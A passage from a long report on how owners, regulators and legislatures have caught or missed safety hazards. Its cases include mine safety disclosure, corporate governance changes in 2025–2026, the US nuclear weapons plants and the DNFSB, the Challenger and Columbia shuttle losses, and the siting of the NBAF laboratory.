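Unhappy owners can also sell. If enough of them do, the share price falls and raising money becomes more expensive. At $100 a share, a company can raise $1 billion by issuing 10 million new shares, but at $80 it has to issue 12.5 million. A lower price also gives managers who own stock a reason to fix whatever is driving investors away. The effect is weak if other investors don't care about the hazard and buy the shares as a bargain, or if the company pays for its projects out of profits. Company insiders, who know most about an undisclosed danger, cannot legally trade on it if it is material.

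### When the damage exceeds the value of the firm

All these tools depend on owners wanting the danger fixed. Because of limited liability, they may not want it fixed if an accident could cost more than the firm is worth.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. The owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. Engineers propose a fix that would remove the danger for $30 million a year. Society would gain a net $70 million a year from the fix, but the owners would lose a net $20 million a year.

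More generally, let *p* be the yearly probability of the accident, *D* the damage, *V* the value of the firm and *c* the yearly cost of a complete fix. Society gains from the fix if *p* × *D* > *c*, but the owners gain only if *p* × min(*D*, *V*) > *c*. In the example, the owners would want the fix only if their firm were worth more than $30 billion. If it were worth $1 billion, they would spend no more than $1 million a year on the fix, so a struggling firm can be especially dangerous. The formula assumes that courts would make the firm pay for the damage, up to the firm's full value. Owners who expect to pay less have even less reason to act.

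Directors could therefore understand an excellent safety report and still reject the fix out of loyalty to the owners. They could not lawfully do so if a statute required the fix, even if breaking the law were cheaper. Under the theory described in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025), corporate law protects shareholders and leaves workers, customers and neighbors to contracts and regulation, because lost business and government penalties should make harming them expensive. But once damages exceed everything the firm owns, further damages cost the owners nothing.

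Owners also have reason to protect the firm's reputation. A careless firm may lose customers, staff and permits long before it causes a catastrophe, and fixing small faults to avoid this may prevent some large ones. But the firm's reputation is already part of its $10 billion value, so owners still cannot lose more than that. Managers may worry more than owners, since they will need other jobs if the firm fails.

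Mandatory insurance could raise the owners' stake in preventing a disaster. If the law made the firm insure against the whole $100 billion loss, a fair premium would be at least $100 million a year, and a $30 million fix that ended the need for insurance would cost the owners far less. Few firms would buy that much insurance voluntarily, because most of it would cover losses their owners would never bear. The insurers would need enough capital to pay the claim and engineers who could tell whether the fix worked.

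Diversified owners may already bear some of the damage through their shares in other companies. For example, if $40 billion of the damage would fall on other listed companies, an index fund that owns 5% of every listed company has an expected loss of $0.5 million a year through the dangerous firm and $2 million a year through the others. Its share of the cost of the fix is $1.5 million a year, so it would be $1 million a year better off if the firm paid for the fix.

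The fund may have trouble acting on this. Its managers earn low fees and may not study the hazard, and a founder whose shares carry extra votes can ignore them. Directors also owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that company. A Meta shareholder sued, arguing that its directors should consider harm to diversified investors' other holdings as well, but a Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2024. The value of investors' portfolios also mostly doesn't reflect deaths and illnesses.

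### Safety records in mining companies' reports

Disclosure to investors seems to have reduced ordinary accidents in American mines. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes how the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about banks, requires publicly traded mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also promptly announce any "imminent danger order", which a government inspector issues to remove miners from a hazardous area.

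Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The records were already public elsewhere, so the researchers could estimate the effect of showing them to investors separately from the effect of publishing them. An early version of the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines and injuries fell by 13%.

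Labor productivity fell too, which suggests that the mines really did change how they worked. Investors also reacted to bad news. In another early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, firms lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, or $39 million for a $10 billion company.

Other changes may explain part of the improvement. An explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, and the tougher enforcement that followed may have affected large public companies differently from small private ones. Mines also report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be underreporting. This is less of a worry because citations, which inspectors write, fell by a similar amount.

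The result may not apply to rare disasters, since everyday injuries are much more common and managers can quickly see whether their number is falling. Government inspectors had already found the faults behind the citations, so investors mostly added pressure to fix known problems. Pressure to meet earnings targets can discourage managers from fixing them.

### Inspection and lawsuits after 2025

Companies can choose which state's law governs their internal affairs, and Delaware has long been the most popular choice. After court rulings that angered some executives, including Elon Musk, several companies left or threatened to leave. Delaware's legislature reacted in "something of a panic", as Lipton puts it, and in March 2025 passed Senate Bill 21, which generally limits shareholder inspections to formal records such as board minutes and the materials directors received. Courts had previously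 ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were inadequate.

A shareholder can use board minutes that never mention safety as evidence that the board had no reporting system. But proving that directors ignored a red flag will probably be harder if they learned of it in a private message.

Texas went further the same year. The state's Senate Bill 29 strengthened legal presumptions in favor of directors, narrowed inspection rights and let companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). SpaceX, which had moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, adopted the 3% threshold (Fortune, 2026). Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* valued such a stake at roughly $53 billion. Very few investors could put that much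 into one company, and a small shareholder like the one who sued Blue Bell's directors could not bring the case alone.

SpaceX also took advantage of a change at the SEC. Companies normally need the agency's cooperation to sell shares to the public on schedule, and for decades it discouraged them from forcing investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. It dropped this objection in September 2025. The policy statement, *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers with Certain Mandatory Arbitration* (2025), takes no position on whether a particular clause is enforceable. It acknowledges that individual arbitration may leave some investors without a financial reason to bring a claim. But it cites a 2013 Supreme Court decision that federal antitrust law does not guarantee an affordable way to pursue every claim, and applies the same reasoning to securities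 law.

SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes first to the Texas Business Court. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that this court cannot hear the most important securities-fraud claims, which federal law reserves for federal courts, so the bylaws send those claims to arbitration. The bylaws also appear to ban class actions in every forum, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026). An investor who lost $15 a share on 200 shares would have a $3,000 claim and would probably spend more than that pursuing it alone. Because arbitration is private, outsiders would also lose some of the court records that show what a company knew and when.

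Lawyers expect a court challenge to SpaceX's shareholder arbitration clause and warn that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. More than 330 companies went public in the year after the SEC's change, but only SpaceX adopted such a clause, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an opinion piece from October 2026.

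A 2025 Delaware amendment requires companies to leave at least one of the state's courts open to these claims, which effectively rules out mandatory arbitration, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. The rule may not last. Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026) summarizes an article by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who expect some states to permit mandatory arbitration clauses and Delaware to come under pressure to follow. They propose that Delaware allow these clauses only in a company's charter, so that a board could not impose one on its own.

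### The proposal to end Rule 14a-8

The SEC has also been withdrawing from disputes over shareholder proposals. A company that wanted to leave a proposal out of its proxy statement used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action letter", in which staff said they would not recommend enforcement. The letters were not binding, but they strongly influenced which proposals reached a vote (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

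On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argued that the rule exceeds the agency's authority, intrudes into state law and may have discouraged states from writing their own rules. State law and company documents would then determine whether a proposal had to appear on the company's ballot. A related change would make it easier for managers to vote other people's shares on a proposal the company had left out, by letting them do so unless the shareholder checked a box to stop them, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026).

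The SEC estimates that companies would save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but McRitchie objects that the agency put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. Public comments closed on November 20, and a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. McRitchie wants congressional committees to hold hearings before that vote.

If the rule is removed, the consequences will depend on state law. Another 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1057, lets some listed companies require anyone making a proposal to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. At a company that sets this requirement, an employee who owns $2,000 of stock and is worried about a relief valve could no longer put a proposal about it to the other shareholders.

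## What did legislatures catch in nuclear weapons programs?

Congress got several dangers in American nuclear weapons fixed before they hurt anyone, but it did much worse at overseeing the plants that made the weapons. It learned of most of the damage there decades late, and it took seven years to create a safety board after its auditors called for outside safety reviews.

### Voting money for a secret

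The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know its purpose. The Army drew the funds from broadly worded military appropriations. By February 1944 the spending was getting hard to hide, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed three House leaders. A few senators learned of the project in June.

Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war contracts. In June 1943 the committee began asking about a huge construction site at Hanford, Washington, where the Manhattan Project was building reactors to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him not to investigate the site, and Truman agreed. Complaints about waste kept arriving, so in March 1944 Truman asked to send someone to inspect it, and Stimson refused.

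Hanford began releasing radioactive iodine into the air in December 1944, eighteen months after the telephone call. Researchers later estimated that it released about 555,000 curies in 1945, compared with roughly 20 from the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. The plant's health staff were measuring the iodine and knew how to reduce it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting used fuel cool for 40 more days before dissolving it cuts the iodine to 1/32. Managers lengthened the cooling time only after the wartime rush for plutonium had ended.

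Truman's investigators might not have prevented any of this, because they were looking for wasted money and the site was still under construction in 1943. But nobody outside the executive branch was in a position even to ask about the iodine.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress gave itself far more access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could send bills to the floor, which joint committees normally cannot do. Some members stayed for decades and came to know the technology well.

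This access helped in late 1960, when members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case with a single American sentry to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. In February 1961 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield warned President Kennedy, and members backed a coded lock that weapons engineers were developing. Some officers feared that the locks would fail in a war. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in NATO countries in June 1962, 16 months after the warning, though fitting them took longer. The lead time can't be calculated because nobody ever stole or misused one of the bombs.

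The committee was much slower to protect the miners who dug the program's uranium. Government doctors began studying them in 1950 and soon found radon gas at levels that had caused lung cancer in European mines. The committee held no hearings devoted to the miners until 1967, when members questioned whether the mines could meet the labor secretary's strict new limit. Several hundred miners in the government's study eventually died of lung cancer.

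Many committee members wanted more bombs, nuclear ships and power stations. Locks did not slow weapons production, whereas ventilating the mines would have made uranium more expensive. The committee treated reactors similarly. In 1957 it wrote a panel of reactor-safety experts into law and made the panel's reports on proposed civilian reactors public, but the weapons plants had no comparable outside board until 1988. The committee's expertise and closeness to the program seem to have helped it find dangers, but its enthusiasm seems to have made it slower to act when the remedy would hurt production. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only a few cases. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, partly because critics thought it too close to the program.

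### Chevaline

The British Parliament had no committee with this kind of access. In the early 1970s the government secretly began Chevaline, an upgrade to help Britain's Polaris missiles get past the defenses around Moscow. Conservative and Labour governments both continued it without telling Parliament the cost. In January 1980 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that it would cost about £1 billion. The 1972 estimate had been £175 million, although inflation explains part of the increase.

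Parliament learned of Chevaline too late to affect it. The government had already spent most of the money, and the missiles entered service in 1982. The Public Accounts Committee criticized the secrecy that year, and the Ministry of Defence afterward began giving Parliament regular reports on the cost of its major projects, which improved oversight of later programs. The dispute was about money, but members who had not heard of the project could not have asked about its safety either.

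### GAO's warning about the weapons plants

By the 1970s the public knew that the American weapons plants existed. Private contractors ran them for the Department of Energy, which from 1977 was responsible for both making the weapons and keeping the plants safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, had no authority over most of the plants, and neither did the federal workplace-safety agency.

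Representative Patricia Schroeder, whose Denver district was near the Rocky Flats plutonium plant, asked GAO whether an outside regulator should take over safety oversight. GAO replied on August 4, 1981, in *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*. It found that the contractors responsible for safety also had to meet production goals. DOE had a similar conflict among its own staff, because its local safety officials worked for field managers who also had to keep the weapons program running. Safety officials at headquarters could only give advice.

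Many of the plants were older than modern safety standards. In June 1976, GAO recommended that the department's predecessor analyze the hazards at every existing facility, and the agency agreed. Five years later, 45 high- or moderate-hazard facilities under the Albuquerque office still had no approved analysis. At Savannah River in South Carolina, where reactors made plutonium and tritium for weapons, officials calculated that reviewing their backlog of 19 analyses would take 28 years. They shortened this to about four years by assigning more staff and making the reviews less thorough.

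Some hazards went unrepaired for years after they were found. A 1975 analysis at the Mound Laboratory in Ohio concluded that a tornado or earthquake could wreck a plutonium building, killing people and causing more than $25 million in damage. Safety officials had asked for money to strengthen the building every year since 1977 and had never received it, while the estimated cost rose from $1.5 million to $2 million. With damage of exactly $25 million, a $2 million repair would pay for itself only if the chance of such a disaster over the building's life was at least 8%. This may help explain why other projects kept getting funded instead, but the calculation leaves out the deaths.

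During these delays, in October 1980, a container of radioactive scrap caught fire and blew apart at Hanford, exposing workers to radiation. The contractor had listed this kind of work as needing a safety analysis but had not done one, and investigators thought an analysis might have prevented the accident. GAO had made its recommendation 52 months earlier. It had not mentioned scrap containers, but it had told the agency to take a specific step that might have revealed the problem.

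GAO thought outside regulation would guarantee independence but would also give more people access to weapons secrets. It also thought outside regulators would be poorly placed to judge the effect on national security. It therefore recommended a stronger safety office inside the department, reporting to the under secretary. It also suggested that Congress consider a law requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review a sample of the plants and report within a year.

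### The road to an outside board

The department disagreed in October 1981. It cited its good safety record, which GAO had acknowledged for injuries and radiation exposures. According to GAO (1982), the department also objected that the regulators did not understand its production reactors, that a review would cost more than it was worth, and that outside oversight could interfere with national security. The objection about expertise was partly valid, since civilian and military reactors differed. But the department's own 1981 study had found that its headquarters reactor-safety staff had shrunk from 17 people to four, only two of whom had significant reactor experience.

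Schroeder asked the auditors to go back. GAO's *DOE's Safety and Health Oversight Program at Nuclear Facilities Could Be Strengthened* (1983) reported better handling of workers' complaints and clearer emergency plans, but found that the underlying conflict remained. Officials told the auditors that the department had taken no direct action on the 1981 report and was instead following its own task force. Until 1984 the assistant secretary in charge of safety also managed the country's emergency oil reserves.

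In September 1985 the department created a separate office for environment, safety and health. When GAO called for outside reviews again in June 1986, the department answered that this office was independent enough. That answer was harder to accept because the Chernobyl reactor had exploded two months earlier, and Hanford's N-Reactor, like Chernobyl's, used graphite and had no full containment building.

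In March 1987 GAO told a Senate committee that the Savannah River reactors might be unable to cool their cores in a severe accident. The contractor had already reduced their power the previous fall. Lower power leaves less heat to remove after a shutdown, so a weak cooling system is more likely to be sufficient. After the hearing, the Department of Energy reduced power further on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, then again at one reactor in February 1988. Keith Fultz, a senior GAO official, described these events in 1988 testimony (Fultz, in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*).

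The N-Reactor shut down in January 1987 and never restarted, and the Savannah River reactors had also shut down by the end of 1988. Congress deserves some credit for keeping up the pressure. But the first reduction in reactor power came before the hearing, and a declining need for new plutonium made the N-Reactor easier to give up.

The department also offered Congress its own advisory committee. GAO's *Oversight at DOE's Nuclear Facilities Can Be Strengthened* (1988) explains why the auditors rejected it. The energy secretary appointed the members, paid for their work, and could ignore their advice without giving a reason. The members also had to consult the secretary before taking up a new subject. GAO wanted an independent body with technical expertise that could review any plant when it needed to, could make the department respond, and would publish its findings.

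In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The board can only advise, but the energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations in writing.

| What GAO warned about or recommended | Date | What changed | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze hazards at every existing facility | June 1976 | Pantex had completed 32 of its 66 analyses | April 1991 | More than 14 years |
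| Give safety a stronger office in the department | August 1981 | Separate safety office | September 1985 | 49 months |
| Have outsiders review plant safety | August 1981 | Law creating the Safety Board | September 1988 | 85 months |
| Weak emergency cooling at Savannah River | March 1987 | Contractor's first power cut | Fall 1986 | None; the cut came first |

Only the power cut directly reduced a physical danger. A new office or board can lead to repairs but doesn't make them itself, so the actual lags for the hazards at most plants were longer than 49 or 85 months. GAO's website now marks all the 1981 recommendations "Closed – Implemented" without describing what the department did or how long it took.

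The 1981 warning came decades too late for many people living near the plants. Hanford's largest iodine releases had happened 36 years earlier, and the public did not learn of them until 1986, when the department released thousands of pages of records. In 1973, one of Hanford's waste tanks leaked about 115,000 gallons over several weeks. Fultz told Congress that contamination had reached groundwater at many sites and that some had moved into drinking water sources. Cleanup would cost tens of billions of dollars, perhaps as much as $100 billion, and some land might never be usable.

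The harm to health is harder to measure. A federal study of about 3,400 people exposed to Hanford's iodine as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the researchers had to reconstruct those doses decades later.

### The plant that Congress left out

The 1988 law left out Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. According to GAO's *More Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991), congressional staff said this was because they worried that outside inspectors would create a security risk and because no safety problems had come to light there. The second reason was circular, because outsiders had done little to look for problems at the plant.

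Soon afterward, in February 1989, a radiation specialist found depleted uranium dust on a worker, and the department learned that people taking apart one type of weapon had occasionally noticed the same black dust since 1984. In May a device leaked tritium, a radioactive gas, which exposed five workers and cost $2 million to $3 million to clean up. The department said all these exposures were below its legal limit. But workplace-safety inspectors who visited later that year found 168 violations, all but one of them serious. Pantex also had a fifth of the recommended number of radiation specialists, four for more than 400 radiation workers.

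The inspectors came because the energy secretary had begun sending special teams to the plants in 1989, the year the FBI raided Rocky Flats. Pantex then hired more safety staff and corrected almost all the violations. Congress extended the Safety Board's authority to Pantex in 1991, about two years after the accidents.

### The Drell panel

Congress acted faster on a danger in the weapons themselves. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical parts of nuclear weapons, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that a fire or crash could set off some older models. A short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert later became one of the engineers' greatest concerns. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with these missiles burned for about three hours at a base in North Dakota, while a strong wind kept the flames away from the missiles.

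The director of another weapons laboratory described the danger to a closed Senate hearing in 1988. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers in June 1990, after press reports in May. This was about two years after the hearing, and engineers had by then been warning officials about older weapons for almost 16 years.

That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. Their report of December 1990 found that only about a quarter of the weapons used a type of explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, and just over half had modern protection against stray electricity. The panel also worried about the new warhead on the Trident II submarine missile because it used a more sensitive explosive and sat close to the missile's fuel. The panel recommended giving safety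 a higher priority in future designs and studying changes to this one. The Navy kept the warhead after studying the possible changes.

The panel could do this work because its members, like the Joint Committee's staff before them, had security clearances and understood weapons design, and because they did not run the program. But its report could not force a redesign. The government retired many of the older weapons in the next few years, probably more because the Cold War was ending than because of the report.

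### Can the Safety Board function in 2026?

The Safety Board has reduced some risks. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake could start a fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos and expose people outside the site to a dangerous dose of radiation. The Energy Department accepted the board's recommendation. It removed tons of combustible material from the building and began strengthening it, though no such earthquake has tested the repairs.

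In late 2026 the board can still inspect plants and publish its findings, but it has lost most of its power to make the energy secretary answer. It needs three members for a quorum and fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, left in January 2025. The acting chair's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A 2020 law lets members stay past the end of their terms only to preserve a quorum, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The board had already lost its quorum, so the acting chair had to leave. Without a quorum, the board cannot hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, and after a year without one it can offer essentially only nonbinding advice.

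The federal safety board, with a staff of about 110, can still find hazards. After a June 2026 fire at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, the board told Congress that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind there since 2023 (Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most glove boxes in the building lack the required automatic fire suppression.

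But the Energy Department has been cutting off the staff's access to information. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the DNFSB (2026) complained that some officials were using its lack of a quorum as a reason not to reply. It also objected to a March memorandum in which department leaders claimed the right to refuse access on the ground that a subject was outside the board's authority. By law, the secretary must give the board whatever access it considers necessary and may refuse only individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their work.

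Lee received no answer and reported to Congress in July that the board's access problems were the worst in its history (DNFSB (2026)). The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, sometimes because it considered the material internal or unrelated to defense nuclear facilities. At the Nevada weapons site, the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases (Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's*).

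In one blocked review, board staff wanted to check the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear weapons, because a faulty tester could send current into a weapon. The department supported two meetings, then paused in March to consider whether the board had authority over the subject. The board still had not been able to do the review by July.

The department is also increasing weapons production and rewriting its safety rules. In August it announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 operating directives and canceled four. The department calls this a move from following procedures to judging performance. Lawmakers wrote to its acting inspector general on November 20 that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardized injury reporting (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for an investigation and a briefing within 30 days.

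The board needs two more members to restore its quorum, and the White House has not nominated enough people, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The last two members to join each waited more than a year from nomination to confirmation. At that pace, two people nominated in January 2027 would join after Lee's term ends that October, leaving the board still one member short of a quorum.

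## What did Congress catch at NASA and in federal disease laboratories?

Congress missed the faults that destroyed two space shuttles, and it helped create the pressure behind the first accident. It did better with a livestock-disease laboratory in Kansas, where it withheld construction money until the government had studied how a virus might escape. The design improved before any dangerous virus arrived, though the site, in the middle of cattle country, did not change.

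### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The rings had to spring into place almost instantly at ignition, but rubber springs back slowly when it is cold, and there was ice on the launch tower that morning.

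NASA engineers saw in 1977 that the booster joint opened slightly under pressure, though its designers had expected it to close. From 1981, workers taking apart used boosters sometimes found O-rings that hot gas had eroded. In August 1985, officials at NASA headquarters heard a detailed briefing on the problem. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had known of the problem early enough to design and build new joints before the accident, but had put schedule and cost first. Nobody proposed grounding the fleet, and NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month repair program.

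A presidential commission had already blamed flawed decision-making at NASA, in which serious concerns failed to reach the top. Thiokol's engineers, for example, had objected to launching in the cold the night before the launch. The House committee thought the bigger problem than poor communication was that managers at every level had the information and misjudged it. If the committee was right, calling NASA's leaders to a hearing in 1985 might have achieved little. Confident managers would have told members that the joint was safe enough, and members would have needed their own engineers to dispute it.

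No congressional committee appears to have heard about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, so there is no lead time to measure. If members had attended the August 1985 briefing, they would have had about five months' warning. That was too short for a redesign, since NASA took 32 months after the accident to fly a new joint. Congress would have had to stop the flights, but it was pushing for more of them.

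NASA made nine flights in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. The committee found that the push to fly more often contributed directly to unsafe launches. It also admitted that Congress and the White House had added to the pressure by treating reliable, competitively priced flights as a near-term goal. The admission is fairly credible because a committee reviewing its own oversight has an incentive to blame the agency instead.

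The committee also admitted a "human inclination" to take each completed flight as a sign that the whole program was sound. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). Members therefore could not tell from those successes whether the risk was 1 in 25 or 1 in 1,000. They would have learned more from NASA's records of scorched O-rings.

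### Columbia

Congress could already get independent advice about the shuttle from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which it had created in 1967 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. The panel's outside experts reviewed NASA's programs and published a report each year. The panel had not caught the O-ring problem, but in 2002 it gave Congress an unusually strong warning.

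In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, Blomberg told a House subcommittee on April 18 of that year that in almost 15 years on the panel he had "never been as concerned for Space Shuttle safety as I am right now." NASA was short of money and spending most of what it had on current flights. It had postponed or canceled safety upgrades, put off repairs to old ground equipment and lost experienced staff. A fuel line on a launch platform built for the Apollo program had just split at a weld that nobody had inspected for years.

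Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Blomberg's testimony came to look prophetic, though he had said that the concern was "not for the present flight or the next" and that safety had not yet been compromised. He expected the danger to come as the shuttle aged, perhaps over another 20 years of service.

Columbia was lost because a piece of insulating foam fell off the external fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Blomberg did not mention foam. The postponed upgrades mostly concerned engines, power units and cockpit displays, so paying for all of them would probably not have saved Columbia.

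Blomberg testified nine and a half months before the accident, but that interval should not be counted as lead time. A member who took the testimony seriously could have voted for more money, but would have had to work out how much. Blomberg gave no figure, and the panel did not review budgets in detail. Nothing in the testimony would have led that member to ask about foam.

The testimony was more accurate about the organization. The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle program had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and that budget and schedule pressure had helped make NASA too willing to accept known problems. A better-funded program might have had more people free to study the foam, but NASA would first have had to see it as a danger.

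Congress did not settle NASA's funding before Columbia was lost. The fiscal year began on October 1, 2002 without a regular budget for the agency, which ran on stopgap funding that largely continued the previous year's spending. In November the White House proposed extending the shuttle's working life and paying for some of the upgrades this would require. Congress passed the year's budget in February 2003, and it became law 19 days after the accident. Lawmakers had added $50 million for the accident investigation.

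The accident board also criticized the safety panel for having too little influence, and all nine panel members resigned that September. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's head. The shuttle retired in 2011, more than a decade earlier than the panel had thought realistic.

### A cattle virus on the mainland

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads through cattle, pigs and sheep faster than any other known animal disease. About ten virus particles can infect a cow, and an infected pig breathes out some 400 million a day. The United States has not had an outbreak since 1929. For decades it allowed research on the live virus only at Plum Island, off Long Island, where there were no farm animals outside the laboratory.

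In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had taken over Plum Island, announced plans for a larger replacement, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. It was considering several mainland sites. Testifying for GAO, Kingsbury (2008) told a House subcommittee in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* that DHS had never studied whether the work would be safe on the mainland. The department was relying on a 2002 study of whether mainland work was technically feasible, which did not settle the question because a laboratory that is technically capable of containing a virus can still release it through human error.

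Such an accident had recently happened in Britain, where the virus escaped in 2007 from a site at Pirbright, southwest of London, probably through a leaking drain. Vehicles carried contaminated mud to nearby farms, and eight outbreaks followed. An island site could have kept the virus away from the farms, though it would not have prevented the leak.

DHS seems to have been unprepared for questions about this. At 12:30 p.m. on the day before Kingsbury testified, its Biodefense Knowledge Center (2008) received a request to estimate, by 8:00 the next morning, the effects of an escape at each proposed site.

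According to GAO's *Biological Research* (2009), the center's scientists later offered to do a more careful analysis, but the department turned them down. In May 2009 it told GAO that the available livestock data were too poor to justify the work. In July it said the same kind of data had been good enough for the analysis it already had.

By then DHS had chosen Manhattan, Kansas. It had rated the safety risk as low at Plum Island and moderate at the Kansas site. The center initially estimated that an outbreak would cost an average of $4.2 billion if it began near the Kansas site, the highest of the six, and $2.8 billion if it began near Plum Island, the lowest. But DHS reasoned that modern equipment would make the risk acceptable anywhere, and it chose Kansas mainly for other reasons, such as the university next door. GAO concluded that DHS had not supported its claim that the work would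 be as safe on the mainland as on the island.

DHS answered that other countries already studied the virus on their mainlands. But Canada's laboratory, in downtown Winnipeg, handled about two large animals at a time. The American laboratory would have room for 166 cattle, and thousands more would be grazing nearby.

### How Congress used the money

Congress both supported and restricted a move to the mainland. In June 2008, a month after Kingsbury's testimony, it ordered the agriculture secretary to issue a permit for the virus at whatever laboratory replaced Plum Island. In September it required DHS to sell the island if the department chose a mainland site. The same law barred the department from using that year's $35.6 million for mainland construction until it had assessed the risk and GAO had reviewed the assessment.

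DHS replied that its environmental study already met this condition. After GAO's critical review, Congress set a stricter condition for the next year's $32 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility*. The department had to assess the Kansas site specifically and have the National Academy of Sciences check the work. This gave members a panel of experts who could question the agency's calculations before anybody was in danger, which they had lacked with the shuttle.

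The panel could judge the assessment, but not the choice of Kansas, and it could not do an assessment of its own. DHS had described the risk as extremely low, but it had not added up the chances of an escape over the 50 years the laboratory would operate. When the panel did so using the department's figures, it found a nearly 70% probability of an escape that infected animals outside. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) put the cost of the resulting outbreak at $9 billion to $50 billion, and warned that both the risk and the cost could be significantly higher.

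To convert the 70% into a yearly risk, assume that the risk *p* is the same every year and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through 50 years without an escape is then (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 0.30 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.30^(1/50) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4% a year, roughly 1 in 42. The real risk would not be constant. It might be higher in the first years, while the staff were learning, and again when the building was old.

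At 2.4% a year, the expected annual loss would be about $210 million to $1.2 billion. Limited liability would let the owners of a private laboratory worth $1 billion ignore most of the losses from a $50 billion outbreak. Congress had less reason to ignore them, because ranchers vote and the government would pay for much of the response.

The panel also found that the designers had omitted backup air filters, partly to save money, although federal guidelines strongly recommended them. The assessment had not accounted for the daily cleaning of the animal rooms, which can throw virus into the air. It also left out the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium, where people could carry the virus to other animals or take it home on their clothes.

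### From 70% to a tenth of 1%

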